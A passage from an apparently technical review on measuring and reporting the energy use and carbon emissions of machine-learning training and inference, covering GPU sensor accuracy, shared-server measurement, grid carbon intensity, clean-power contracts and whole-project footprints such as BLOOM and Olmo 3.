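van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025) point out in *PowerSensor3* that even the instant power readings arrive only about ten times a second, which is too slow to measure a single GPU operation. They designed an external sensor that takes 20,000 readings a second, with parts that cost less than €100.

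Short measurements are the least accurate. When Yang and colleagues ran nine standard programs once each and used the uncorrected readings, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average and by up to 70%. They then repeated each program for at least five seconds or 32 times, with short delays so that the sensor's window fell on different parts of the work. They also ran four separate trials and discarded the readings from the start of each. These changes reduced the average error to about 5%.

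The remaining 5% error comes from the electrical components on each card, and repeating the measurement cannot remove it. Nvidia states in its documentation that readings are accurate to within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found errors of about 5%, or 35 watts on an H100 at full power.

Over a training run that lasts hours, sampling errors should largely average out. Kocher and colleagues trained 500 image models and compared readings from nvidia-smi with those from their meter. For single passes through the data, which took about 12 seconds each, the correlation was 0.64, because nvidia-smi often returned too few readings. For complete training runs it was 0.99. Reading NVML directly gave 0.99 for single passes as well, so a script that reads NVML is safer than one that calls nvidia-smi.

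Some GPUs also have a hardware counter that adds up the energy used, so a program needs to read it only at the start and end of a measurement. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) relies on this counter for all its results. The T4 cards on a free cloud service had the counter, but the A40 and RTX 3090 cards in a university department did not.

### Shared servers

Researchers usually lack administrator rights on shared servers, and Linux by default lets only administrators read the processor's RAPL energy counters. Without access to the counters, the version of CodeCarbon that Bouza Heguerte and colleagues tested was meant to assume that the processor drew half its rated power. CarbonTracker left the processor out of its figure, and experiment-impact-tracker did not run. When the team booked two of the V100 server's eight GPUs, however, CodeCarbon reported zero for the central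 processors.

On shared machines, other users' jobs inflate the reported figure because RAPL measures the whole processor. According to *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025), CodeCarbon cannot measure individual processor cores and so overestimates processor energy on shared systems. This matters little when most of the computation runs on a GPU. In that study, the error raised the figures for traditional classifiers, which run on the central processor, but they still used less energy than language models.

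Measuring a GPU reserved for one job gives a much more accurate energy figure than measuring the server's total power. *Minibatch persistency* tested the power reading from a busy university server and found that it overstated the job's energy by a factor of about 11. Subtracting the server's idle power did not help while other jobs were running, and the cluster did not allow exclusive use of the server.

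A second cluster provided whole-server energy readings, after about sixteen hours of queueing for each measurement. During a run, the whole server used 210.9 kilojoules and the GPU used 54.5, a ratio of 3.9. Most of the difference came from seven idle GPUs, the central processor and the fans. The job raised the server's power draw by 349 watts and the GPU's by 270, so it added only about 80 watts outside the GPU. Whether the idle GPUs belong in the total depends on the system boundary.

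*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) uses CodeCarbon's process mode on a server with eight H100s and states that the result excludes the server's substantial idle draw. Excluding it is reasonable if readers know. But in the 2023 tests, process mode changed little except the memory figure, and the GPU readings still covered everything running on the cards, so the mode may separate jobs less completely than readers might expect from its name.

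Administrators can produce more accurate energy figures than users can. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) describes a system that combines GPU readings with metered power strips. It divides each GPU's energy among jobs according to how much each job used the GPU, and divides the energy of fans, memory and other parts according to how long each job ran. Kocher and colleagues suggest that administrators take the simpler step of publishing how much power a server's unmetered parts draw when idle and when busy. On their own server, a correction of this kind reduced CodeCarbon's maximum error from 10.3% to 8.9%, or to 6.6% when they also estimated the load beforehand.

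Users also rarely know how much electricity goes to cooling, so the tools assume different values of PUE. In 2023, Green Algorithms, another web form, used a default of 1.67, CarbonTracker used 1.55 and Eco2AI used 1, while CodeCarbon included PUE only for commercial clouds. Using 1.67 for a facility with a true PUE of 1.145, the average that Smith and colleagues give for AI servers, would overstate the energy by 46%. Converting energy to emissions adds a separate uncertainty. Researchers who reach a model only through a service cannot use any of these methods.

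### When an error changes the conclusion

Many papers use energy figures to argue that a new method needs less energy than an old one. The conclusion then depends on whether the tool captured the same share of the energy in both cases:

True ratio = reported ratio × (share captured for the old method / share captured for the new method)

Suppose a paper reports a 20% energy saving, a new-to-old ratio of 0.8. If the tool measured all of the old method's energy but only 60% of the new method's, the true ratio is 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33, so the new method uses a third more energy. With a reported tenfold saving, the same error gives a ratio of 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17, still a sixfold saving. The table applies the formula to the worst case for several kinds of error.

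| Errors in the two figures | Reported 20% saving | Reported tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Same share captured for both | 20% less energy | 10 times less |
| GPU sensors 5% high and 5% low | 12% less | 9 times less |
| CodeCarbon captures 80% and 70% | 9% less | 8.8 times less |
| One exact, the other 40% low | 33% more | 6 times less |
| Rated power, 40% high and 40% low | 87% more | 4.3 times less |

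Even a 20% saving is detectable when errors are as consistent as those Fischer found for CodeCarbon. Rated power is much less suitable for comparisons. It assigns the same wattage to both methods on the same machine, so an estimate based on it compares only their running times. If a new method takes 20% less time but draws 30% more power, the estimate shows a 20% saving, although the method uses 4% more energy.

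*The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) cites Fischer's figure of a 20% to 30% deviation and argues that its own comparisons remain sound because the deviation is consistent. This is plausible for two models that run on the same GPU. But the paper also compares programs that run mainly on the central processor with models that run on a GPU, and it concedes that the size of the gap between them depends on CodeCarbon's estimates for the processor and memory. Yang and colleagues likewise consider comparisons reliable on one GPU but not between GPUs, because each card has its own error.

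A constant bias in watts can distort a comparison between two methods, even on one machine, if their run times differ. Suppose the old method runs for 100 seconds with the GPU at 300 watts, and the new one runs for 150 seconds at 160 watts. The GPU uses 30 kilojoules with the old method and 24 with the new one, a saving of 20%. If the rest of the machine draws a steady 200 watts, the totals are 50 and 54 kilojoules, so the new method uses 8% more.

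*Minibatch persistency* gives a simple check for this problem. If E is GPU energy, t is running time and P is the constant power of the rest of the machine, then:

Total energy ratio = (E_new + P × t_new) / (E_old + P × t_old)

Whatever the value of P, this ratio lies between the ratio of GPU energies and the ratio of running times. If the new method uses less GPU energy and takes less time, a constant draw elsewhere cannot reverse the result. The paper compares ordinary training with training that uses each batch of data four times in a row. In one comparison, the ratios were 0.879 for GPU energy and 0.875 for time, so the saving would be about 12% however much constant power the sensor missed.

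If the two ratios fall on opposite sides of 1, the authors need to measure the whole machine's energy use. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues found that energy use was steady from one pass through the data to the next, so metering a few passes of each method and extrapolating should be enough.

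## Electricity-grid data: why the same run can have very different emissions

The 288 kWh run from the first worked example would emit about 7 kg of CO2-equivalent on a grid with a carbon intensity of 0.025 kg per kWh, 109 kg at 0.38 and 128 kg at 0.445. The lowest intensity is typical of a grid powered almost entirely by hydroelectricity, and the highest is the 2024 world average according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The model, code and hardware are the same in all three cases, so two papers can report very different emissions for reasons unrelated to their methods.

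### Carbon intensity by place

Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, calculated that a job in Estonia would emit 30 times as much as the same job in Quebec. Quebec gets most of its electricity from hydroelectric dams, while Estonia burned mainly oil shale, one of the most carbon-intensive fuels. They also measured the energy two translation models used for 1,000 short texts. For the same energy saving, the more efficient model would have cut emissions by 0.09 grams in Quebec and 3.04 grams in Estonia.

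The 30-fold figure uses averages from 2017, so the Estonian value is too old to apply to a run today, but the gap between clean and dirty grids is still about as wide. In *Green AI Carbon Optimizer*, Chen, Gao and Zou (2026) collected carbon intensities for more than 100 cloud regions, the areas where cloud companies group their data centres. The table applies some of these to the 288 kWh run, along with the Texas value used for Olmo 3 and the IEA's world average for 2025.

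| Grid | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | Emissions of the 288 kWh run |
|---|---|---|
| Montréal | 0.022 | 6 kg |
| Stockholm | 0.040 | 12 kg |
| São Paulo | 0.090 | 26 kg |
| Oregon | 0.120 | 35 kg |
| Texas | 0.332 | 96 kg |
| Singapore | 0.410 | 118 kg |
| World average, 2025 | 0.435 | 125 kg |
| Tokyo | 0.510 | 147 kg |
| Sydney | 0.680 | 196 kg |

Chen, Gao and Zou estimate that a run whose GPUs use 320 kWh would emit 7.74 kg at Google's site in Montréal and 272 kg at Amazon's in Sydney, a 35-fold difference. Most of this comes from the grid, because electricity in Sydney produces 31 times the emissions per kWh of electricity in Montréal. The rest comes from the data centres, for which they assume a PUE of 1.10 in Montréal and 1.25 in Sydney.

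Some carbon intensities go out of date quickly. The IEA expects the world average to fall to 0.360 kg of CO2 per kWh by 2030, and the European Union's to fall by around 13% a year. At that rate, a European value that is one year old would overstate emissions by about 15%, and one that is five years old would give about twice the correct figure. Values also differ in what they cover. Henderson and colleagues count the whole life cycle of a power source, including construction and waste, which gives hydroelectricity 0.024 kg per kWh and coal 0.82. The IEA's figures cover only CO2 from generating the electricity.

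The share of renewable power is a poor substitute for carbon intensity, because it does not show whether the remaining electricity comes from nuclear plants or coal. When Chen, Gao and Zou ranked regions by renewable share alone, Stockholm came first, even though its emissions were 82% higher than Montréal's.

These differences are large enough to reverse almost any comparison of methods. If a new method needs 144 kWh and an old one needs 288, the new one emits 98 kg in Sydney while the old one emits 6 kg in Montréal. Henderson and colleagues therefore ranked algorithms by energy on their public leaderboard. For comparisons in carbon units, they suggest applying one fixed carbon intensity to all algorithms, which gives the same ranking as energy.

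### Average and marginal intensity

Carbon intensity also changes by the hour. Henderson and colleagues wrote software that looked up the intensity of California's grid every five minutes and found that daytime experiments caused about two thirds of the emissions that night-time ones did, because of the state's solar plants. That comparison uses average intensity, which is the grid's total emissions in an hour divided by the electricity it supplies in that hour.

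Marginal intensity is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of whichever power plant raises its output when demand increases slightly. Wind turbines and solar panels usually produce all they can already, so the plant that responds is often one that burns gas or coal, even when most of the supply is clean. The two measures can rank the same hours in opposite orders. In this invented example, coal power emits 0.9 kg per kWh, gas power 0.4 and solar power nothing:

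| | Noon | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 70% solar, 30% coal | 100% gas |
| Plant that responds to extra demand | Coal | Gas |
| Average intensity | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Marginal intensity | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 10 kWh job, by average intensity | 2.7 kg | 4.0 kg |
| 10 kWh job, by marginal intensity | 9.0 kg | 4.0 kg |

Running the job in the evening instead of at noon would avoid 5 kg of emissions, because at noon the coal plant would burn more coal to supply the extra 10 kWh. A researcher who goes by average intensity would choose noon, so marginal intensity is the better guide to when and where to run a job.

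Average intensity is better for dividing up past emissions. If the grid supplies 1,000 kWh at noon, its power plants emit 270 kg. Customers' reported emissions add up to that total if they all use the average intensity, but to 900 kg if they all use the marginal intensity. Marginal intensity is also harder to determine, since analysts have to estimate which plant would have responded to a change in demand. An hourly estimate also leaves out longer-term effects, such as a new power station built to supply a data centre that will run for decades.

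The marginal carbon intensity of a run in Quebec can be higher than the province's average. If Quebec would otherwise have exported the electricity to a neighbour that generates power from gas, the neighbour has to burn more gas to replace it.

### Moving or delaying a run

In their 2022 study of cloud computing, Dodge and colleagues used marginal intensity to estimate how much researchers can cut emissions by choosing where and when to run a job. They recorded the energy GPUs used to train 11 language and vision models, and calculated what each run would have emitted in 16 regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud (nine in North America, six in Europe and one in Australia). The organisation WattTime supplied marginal intensities for every five minutes of 2020.

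The region had the largest effect. Training a small BERT model for 36 hours on eight GPUs used 37.3 kWh, which would have emitted about 7 kg in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest. Emissions within each region changed little from month to month. The largest job, a partial training run of a model with 6.1 billion parameters, used 13,812 kWh over eight days on 256 GPUs. Dodge and colleagues estimate that the complete training would have emitted 21 to 78 tonnes, depending on the region.

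The ratio of the dirtiest region to the cleanest is less than four here, compared with about 30 in the studies that use averages. The lists of regions differ, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the gap, because many clean grids still rely on fossil fuels to meet extra demand. Moving a run to a clean grid may therefore reduce global emissions by much less than average intensities imply.

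Time of day had a smaller effect. For a BERT fine-tuning run of about six hours in the central United States, starting at midnight instead of 6 a.m. raised emissions by up to 8%. Dodge and colleagues also simulated two ways to use this variation to reduce emissions. With a flexible start, the researcher picks the starting time with the lowest emissions within a set period, and the job runs without interruption. With pausing, the job stops whenever carbon intensity is high and resumes when it falls. The table gives the savings averaged over the year and all 16 regions.

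| Job | Normal length | Flexible start, up to 24 hours later | Pausing, up to 24 hours longer | Pausing, up to twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet 201, an image classifier | 25 minutes | 25.9% | 27.1% | 3.1% |
| BERT, fine-tuning | 6 hours | 14.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| BERT, full training | 36 hours | 3.4% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| 6.1-billion-parameter model, partial training | 8 days | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |

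A short job can fit into the cleanest part of the day, while an eight-day job runs through clean and dirty hours whenever it starts. In the western United States, where carbon intensity varies widely, a flexible start cut emissions by up to 80% for the 25-minute DenseNet job. It cut them by less than 1.5% for the eight-day job in every region. When each job could take twice as long, pausing cut emissions by up to about 25% for the long job and less than 10% for the short one, but the long job had eight extra days and the short one only 25 extra minutes. When both can take 24 hours longer, pausing also saves a larger percentage on the short job.

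Percentages make the savings on short jobs look more important than they are. The DenseNet job used about 0.04 kWh and would have emitted roughly 30 grams even in the dirtiest region. Cutting the eight-day job's emissions by 2.5% would save about 70 kg, even at the carbon intensity of the cleanest region.

All these savings are upper limits. The simulation used historical data, so it could always select the best hours, while WattTime's forecasts extended only 24 hours ahead. It also assumed that pausing and restarting take no time or energy. In practice, a server that waits for cleaner electricity still draws power. When idle, the Brookhaven server drew about 30% as much power as in its more demanding ResNet run. If it waited as long as it worked, and its owner would otherwise have switched it off, the idle power would more than cancel an 11% saving.

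Researchers could also move a job between regions while it runs. Vergallo, Cruz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of the 'Follow-the-Sun' Strategy in Mitigating the Carbon Footprint* with four programs that detect bank fraud. Training them took 2.5 to 16 hours and used at most 3.3 kWh. The researchers measured the energy on one machine in Italy, then simulated moving the work among seven European cities using marginal intensities from 2021.

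Moving the jobs without delaying them cut emissions by 5.9% on average. When the jobs could also finish up to 24 hours late, the average saving was 14.6%, compared with 5.7% for choosing only the start time in one place and 6.5% for pausing. The saving for the longest job was only 10%. Vergallo and colleagues did not compare moving a job with choosing the cleanest city at the start and staying there, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the moves.

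The simulation assumed free capacity in every city, instant transfers and no overhead for stopping and restarting. The dataset was also small, about 0.32 GB after compression. Moving a large model would take more energy. Resuming training with Adam requires about 12 bytes per parameter, or 156 GB for a 13-billion-parameter model. At the 0.023 kWh per GB that Vergallo and colleagues assume, one transfer uses 3.6 kWh, or 5.8% of the energy of the Llama2-13b run at Brookhaven. That would cancel nearly all of the 5.9% average saving.

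Both studies use data from before the recent growth in solar power, which may have widened the daily swings in emissions from electricity in some regions. Even so, choosing a region before a long run is simpler than pausing or moving it, and probably avoids more emissions.

### Clean power bought by contract

Companies can also report lower emissions by buying clean electricity under contract, without changing where or when they use it. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for corporate emissions, puts purchased electricity in a category called Scope 2 and requires companies to report it in two ways:

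- The location-based method uses the average intensity of the grid that supplies the building.
- The market-based method uses the intensity of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, often through certificates that each represent a quantity of clean power.

In Sydney, the 288 kWh run emits 196 kg by the location-based method. The same run emits nothing by the market-based method if the data centre's owner has bought enough wind-power certificates. Unless a paper names the method, readers cannot tell whether a low figure comes from a clean grid or from purchased certificates.

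The current Scope 2 rules, from 2015, allow a loose match between the electricity a company uses and the electricity it pays for. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* (2025) gives the example of a building in California that uses electricity at night and covers it with certificates for daytime generation in Texas. The rules also allow double counting. Suppose a grid supplies 500 kWh of solar power and 500 kWh of gas power, and the gas power produces 200 kg of emissions. One company buys certificates for all the solar power and reports zero. If a second company uses the other 500 kWh and applies the grid's average of 0.2 kg per kWh, it reports 100 kg, and nobody reports the other 100 kg. The second company should use the figure for the residual mix, the electricity that nobody has claimed, but many grids don't have a published one.

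Contracts can reduce emissions when they pay for new wind or solar plants, and the Protocol describes corporate investment as a key driver of clean-energy development. But contracts do not change which plants increase their output when a job starts. Dodge and colleagues therefore advise researchers to ignore contracts when deciding where and when to run, since "purchasing clean energy is not the same as consuming clean energy". Henderson and colleagues also leave contracts out of their calculations, partly because the clean power may not arrive until years later.

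The GHG Protocol has proposed stricter rules. Companies would have to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and the power would have to come from a plant that could plausibly supply their grid. Smaller companies would be exempt from hourly matching. Marginal intensity would remain outside Scope 2, in a separate statement about the effects of a company's actions. The Protocol took comments until 31 January 2026 and at that time expected to publish the final standard in 2027.

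According to the sustainability news site Trellis, the proposal drew more than 1,100 comments, and the official summary shows very low support for compulsory hourly matching. On 29 July 2026, GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would revise the draft and consider allowing several reporting approaches. It will also merge its corporate standards with one from the International Organization for Standardization. A joint consultation is due in the second quarter of 2027 and the final standard in the fourth quarter of 2028, so the 2015 rules still apply. GHG Protocol advises companies that want to start earlier to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their actions separately, without subtracting one from another.

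Some organisations are adopting hourly tracking anyway. Google tracks its clean-energy purchases hour by hour (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*). *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the SBTi, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation each hour. Such data could eventually help researchers who rent machines from these companies, but only if the companies break it down by data centre.

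### When the author does not know the location

Cloud customers usually choose a region when they rent a machine, so they can find the region in their account and look up its grid. The software by Henderson and colleagues estimates the location from the machine's internet address and uses the smallest area it has data for, such as California rather than the whole United States. An author should check the result, because the address can point to the wrong place if the connection passes through another network.

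People who use a closed model often don't know where it runs or how much energy it uses. *GreenPassport* (Lu, 2026) proposes labelling each input to an emissions estimate as measured, disclosed, estimated or missing, and giving a range for uncertain values. One of its tests assumes a carbon intensity of 0.25 to 0.50 kg per kWh for a service in the United States and a PUE of 1.10 to 1.50, so 240 kWh of GPU energy produces between 66 and 180 kg of emissions.

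Lu allows the claim that one service emits less than another only if the first service's highest estimate is below the second's lowest. A run with a range of 66 to 180 kg could not be reported as emitting less than one that emitted 96 kg in Texas. The test is strict, but without it an author could choose favourable assumptions for one service and unfavourable ones for the other.

If even the country is unknown, the grids in the table above give a range of 6 to 196 kg for the 288 kWh run. The world average gives 125 kg, which would be about 20 times too high if the server was in Montréal. An author in this position should report the energy used and the emissions it would produce on a few named grids. *Energy Usage Reports* (Lottick, Susai and colleagues, 2019) proposed software that produces such comparisons automatically.

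### Kilowatt-hours first

These problems are a reason to report kilowatt-hours first, then the place, the time and the carbon intensity used. A reader can convert 288 kWh to emissions for any grid, or correct the calculation when better data appear. Emissions alone are not enough to work out electricity use, because 96 kg could come from about 140 kWh in Sydney or about 4,400 kWh in Montréal.

Energy figures depend partly on location because they usually include the building's PUE, so authors should also give the energy before PUE. Dates are enough to show when a run of several days took place, but for a short run authors should also give the hour. The Protocol's draft sensibly ranks an annual carbon-intensity figure for the local grid above an hourly figure for the whole country. It also ranks figures higher if they account for electricity imported from other grids, which may be much dirtier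 or cleaner than local generation.

In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) want papers to state emissions explicitly, so that researchers compete on more than model quality. They estimate that good practice can cut the energy of training by up to 100 times and its emissions by up to 1,000 times. The extra factor of ten has to come from cleaner electricity, which researchers have no reason to seek if they look only at kilowatt-hours.

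This is a good argument for reporting emissions as well as energy. An optimiser that is 1.4 times as fast cuts computation by about 29%, while moving from the dirtiest to the cleanest region in the study by Dodge and colleagues cuts emissions by about 74%, even by the marginal measure. Training is also easy to move, since no user is waiting for a reply. Vergallo and colleagues describe combining the two improvements, with researchers first making an algorithm use less energy and then running it where and when the electricity is cleaner.

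Emissions are still a poor basis for judging a method. A laboratory in Sydney that owns its servers cannot easily move them, and ranking papers by emissions would penalise it for its local grid. Henderson and colleagues recommend using emissions statements only to raise awareness, because some researchers have little access to clean grids. They also suggest that conferences award badges to papers whose authors deliberately ran their experiments in clean regions, which would reward the choice of location separately from the quality of the algorithm.

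If the example run had taken place in Oregon, two sentences would be enough for a complete statement: "The GPUs used 240 kWh, or 288 kWh with a PUE of 1.2, in Oregon from 3 to 7 March 2026. At a location-based average intensity of 0.120 kg per kWh, this corresponds to 35 kg of CO2-equivalent."

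## Records of whole projects and commercial services: what a final-run figure leaves out

A complete statement about one training run, like the one for the Oregon example, can still leave out most of a project's emissions, because researchers usually train many trial versions before the one they publish. In four projects whose teams recorded the rest of the work, the final runs accounted for between 0.05% and 63% of each project's emissions. People who use closed models have no such records, so they rely on the owner's disclosures or on estimates from token counts.

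### One paper, 4,789 training jobs

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum went through the logs of an earlier project of Strubell's, which had produced an award-winning paper and LISA, a model that analyses the grammar of sentences. Over 172 days, the team ran 4,789 training jobs in 123 searches for good hyperparameters. The shortest job crashed after three minutes and the longest took nine days. Together they used 239,942 GPU-hours, equivalent to 58 GPUs running continuously for the whole period.

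Training LISA once took about 120 GPU-hours and emitted about 18 kg of CO2-equivalent, assuming an average PUE and the average American grid. The whole project emitted about 36 tonnes, or 2,000 times as much. A reader who wants to adapt LISA to a new dataset needs a figure between these two. Strubell and colleagues estimate that adapting it takes 24 jobs, which would have cost $1,238 to $4,205 on Google's cloud, compared with $103,000 to $350,000 for the whole project.

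### The "five cars" claim

The same paper is the source of the famous claim that training one AI model emits as much as five cars. Researchers at Google had found a new translation model, the Evolved Transformer, by neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate designs and keeps the best. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2-equivalent, about five times the 126,000 pounds their table gave for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel. The table listed the search under the heading "Training one model", so readers could easily take it for a single training run. The figure for training the ordinary Transformer, one row above, was 192 pounds.

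The search had taken 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues multiplied this by the time per step of a full-size Transformer on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, then converted the hours to emissions using average values for PUE and the American grid. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) corrected the estimate in two stages.

| What the calculation assumes | Emissions |
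|---|---|
| Full-size model, eight P100 GPUs, average American data centre | 284 tonnes |
| The smaller model used in the search, one P100 GPU, average American data centre | 15.2 tonnes |
| The smaller model, Google's own chips and data centre | 3.2 tonnes |

The first step corrects a mistake about the experiment, which saved time by testing designs on a smaller model and with an eighth of the batch size. The smaller model cuts the time per step by a factor of 2.3, and the smaller batch needs one GPU instead of eight. Together these lower the estimate by a factor of 18.7. The second step replaces hypothetical hardware with the TPU v2 chips and the Georgia data centre that Google used, which lowers the estimate by a further factor of almost five. The original estimate was therefore 88 times too high for the search as Google ran it.

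Better reporting would have prevented both errors. Google's paper on the search described the smaller model but scattered the details over several subsections. The TPU's power draw was not public, so Strubell and colleagues had to leave the energy column of their table blank, even though their running time on Google's chips, 32,623 hours, was almost exactly right. Patterson and colleagues later measured 208 watts per chip. With that figure and the same average PUE and grid as before, the 2019 estimate would have been about 10,700 kWh (32,623 × 0.208 × 1.58) and 4.6 tonnes.

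Patterson and colleagues also compared two online calculators with their own figures for several training runs. The calculators' estimates ranged from 0.53 to 2.42 times those figures, so even the least accurate was much closer than an estimate based on the wrong experiment.

Most of Patterson's team worked at Google, and the team included the people who had run the search, so they had an interest in a low figure. But they published every step and thanked Strubell for suggestions on the paper.

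They also object to counting the search's emissions as part of training one model, since other projects can reuse the design it finds. Google's chatbot Meena reused this one, the Evolved Transformer, and they estimate that this saved 48.5 tonnes, 15 times what the search emitted. That estimate implies that the design cut Meena's training emissions by a third, but they measured a saving of 25% on translation. A 25% saving for Meena would be 32 tonnes, still ten times the search's emissions.

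The case for counting development energy is just as strong after the correction. Training the Evolved Transformer once on Google's chips took about 30 kWh, while the search for its architecture took 7,500 kWh, 250 times as much.

Some later authors published the calculation themselves. *Primer* (2021), which describes another architecture search, reports 2.06 tonnes for 1,145.8 days of TPU time. It also reports 29.26 tonnes for two large training runs, but the printed inputs multiply to 2.93, so someone misplaced a decimal point. Readers can find this error only because the paper includes the inputs.

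### Large language models

BLOOM is an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters, which a large research collaboration trained on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. *BLOOM* (2022) reports 433 MWh of energy use and 25 tonnes of carbon emissions for the final training run. According to a separate study by Luccioni and colleagues, which the paper also reports, the final run produced about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing. The other 63% came from work such as intermediate training runs and evaluation. If the 37% corresponds to the 25 tonnes, the total was about 68 tonnes. The developers of OPT, a similar model from Meta, estimated that experiments and comparisons roughly doubled their footprint.

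BLOOM's emissions are low for its energy use because its grid emitted only 0.057 kg per kWh, according to *LLaMA* (2023). At the American average of 0.385, they would have been about 180 tonnes. Estimates made without knowing the location can be far off. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which estimates the footprints of many models from incomplete information, puts BLOOM at 220 tonnes, compared with published figures of 50 to 80 tonnes. The paper attributes the gap to its assumptions about location and electricity. Its estimate for GPT-4, about 15,000 tonnes, is close to an earlier one of 12,000 to 15,000, but this agreement doesn't show that either is accurate.

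Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, kept fuller records for the models that preceded Olmo 3, which had between 20 million and 13 billion active parameters. They counted 493 tonnes in total:

- Final training runs: 312 tonnes, or 63%.
- Development: 159 tonnes, or 32%, from 813 runs that took 680,000 GPU-hours.
- Hardware manufacture: 22 tonnes, or 4%.

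The division between development and final runs is partly a matter of choice. The 312 tonnes counted for final runs include about 29 tonnes from six models that the team trained for internal experiments and did not release. Counting those models as development would raise development emissions from 51% to 66% of final-run emissions.

The figure for manufacture is the least certain. Morrison and colleagues took a value from the BLOOM study, 3,700 kg of emissions for a server with eight GPUs, and spread it over four years of continuous use. A server that is idle half the time would have twice the manufacturing emissions per hour of work. Manufacture's share of total emissions also depends on the grid. With electricity as clean as BLOOM's, that share would have been about 22%, because the emissions from electricity would have been much lower.

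For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues counted about 4,251 tonnes: 647 from final runs, 2,757 from development, 675 from generating training data and 172 from manufacture. Much of the development work took place in post-training, the stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pre-training and more than 91% in every stage of post-training, because the final run of each post-training stage is short and the team tried many versions.

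The final post-training runs used comparatively little energy. For the larger reasoning model, they took 98 MWh, mostly to generate long practice answers, whereas training its base model took 1,515 MWh. A report that covers only pre-training therefore counts most of the energy used in the final runs, though it omits most of the energy used by the whole project.

Measured in GPU-hours, development's share of total compute doubled, from 41% (680,000 of 1.65 million) in Morrison and colleagues' 2025 paper to 82% for Olmo 3. They describe the earlier share as about 50%, but that figure compares development with final training, not with the total. Reported total emissions grew eightfold, partly because the newer study multiplies GPU power by 1.74 to include other computing equipment, while the 2025 study counted only the GPUs and the building's overhead on them. With the same factor, the earlier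 total would have been about 840 tonnes and the growth about fivefold.

The table compares the four projects. They do not all count the same things, and the LISA and BLOOM totals leave out manufacture.

| Project | Final run or runs | Everything counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 0.018 tonnes | 36 tonnes | 2,000 |
| BLOOM | 25 tonnes | About 68 tonnes | 2.7 |
| Models before Olmo 3 | 312 tonnes | 493 tonnes | 1.6 |
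| Olmo 3 | 647 tonnes | 4,251 tonnes | 6.6 |

Final training runs seem to account for a small share of research computing at large companies, as they did for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs took only 10% to 23% of the research computing budget at three major AI companies. The whole budget would then be four to ten times the cost of the final runs.

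Patterson and colleagues hoped that researchers would find a rule of thumb for estimating a project's total footprint from its final run. That is unlikely, because the ratio of the total to the final run ranges from 1.6 to 2,000. It varies because a team can run thousands of full trials of a small model, while developers of a large model do most of their experiments on smaller versions. Teams can only determine the ratio reliably by keeping the logs that most computing clusters already record.

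Patterson and colleagues also warn that outsiders cannot verify researchers' claims about development but can check a final run if the paper gives enough detail. Researchers can meet this objection by reporting the development and final-run figures separately, so that readers who distrust the first can still use the second.

### Google's figure for a prompt

Elsworth and colleagues' August 2025 disclosure about Google's Gemini is still the most detailed from the owner of a closed model. It puts the median text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours, or 0.10 counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres. Even the higher figure leaves out the internet connection, the user's device, data storage and all training.

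Elsworth and colleagues calculated their median in an unusual way. They ranked the models behind Gemini from lowest to highest average energy per prompt, counted prompts up the list until they reached the middle prompt, and reported the average for the model that served it. The 0.24 watt-hours is therefore an average over all the prompts that one model answered, long and short. They avoided the mean over all models because a few very demanding prompts would raise it. But calculating total electricity use requires that mean and the number of prompts. Google published neither, so outsiders cannot calculate how much electricity Gemini uses.

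Google's figure for the energy used by a median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies about 8 watt-hours at the start. Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The median depends on which model serves the middle prompt, so it can drop suddenly when that prompt moves from a large model to a small one, even if neither model has become more efficient. Google counts smaller models among its improvements, and users do get their answers with less energy. But the 33-fold fall doesn't show how the energy used by the most demanding prompts, or total consumption, has changed.

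Emissions per prompt fell 44-fold, about 1.3 times the reduction that lower energy use explains. Google used the market-based method, under which the carbon intensity of its electricity fell from 0.135 to 0.094 kg per kWh, a factor of 1.4. (Emissions from making the hardware fell slightly more slowly, which brings the overall factor down to 1.3.) The average intensity of the grids that supply its data centres fell only from 0.366 to 0.345 kg per kWh, a factor of 1.06, so nearly all of the extra reduction came from contracts for clean power. At the grid average, the electricity for a median prompt in 2025 would have emitted about 0.083 grams, compared with the 0.023 grams that Google reports.

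In *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, Llopis-Garcia (2026) reviewed what AI companies publish and found that no major provider reports energy per token. The French company Mistral AI reports 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent for a 400-token response from its assistant, nearly 40 times the 0.03 grams Google reports for a median prompt. The two figures are hardly comparable because Google does not state the length of its median prompt or response, and it deducts contracted power. Microsoft researchers published a median of 0.31 watt-hours, but they calculated it from a model of how data centres serve requests.

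### From a typical prompt to a total

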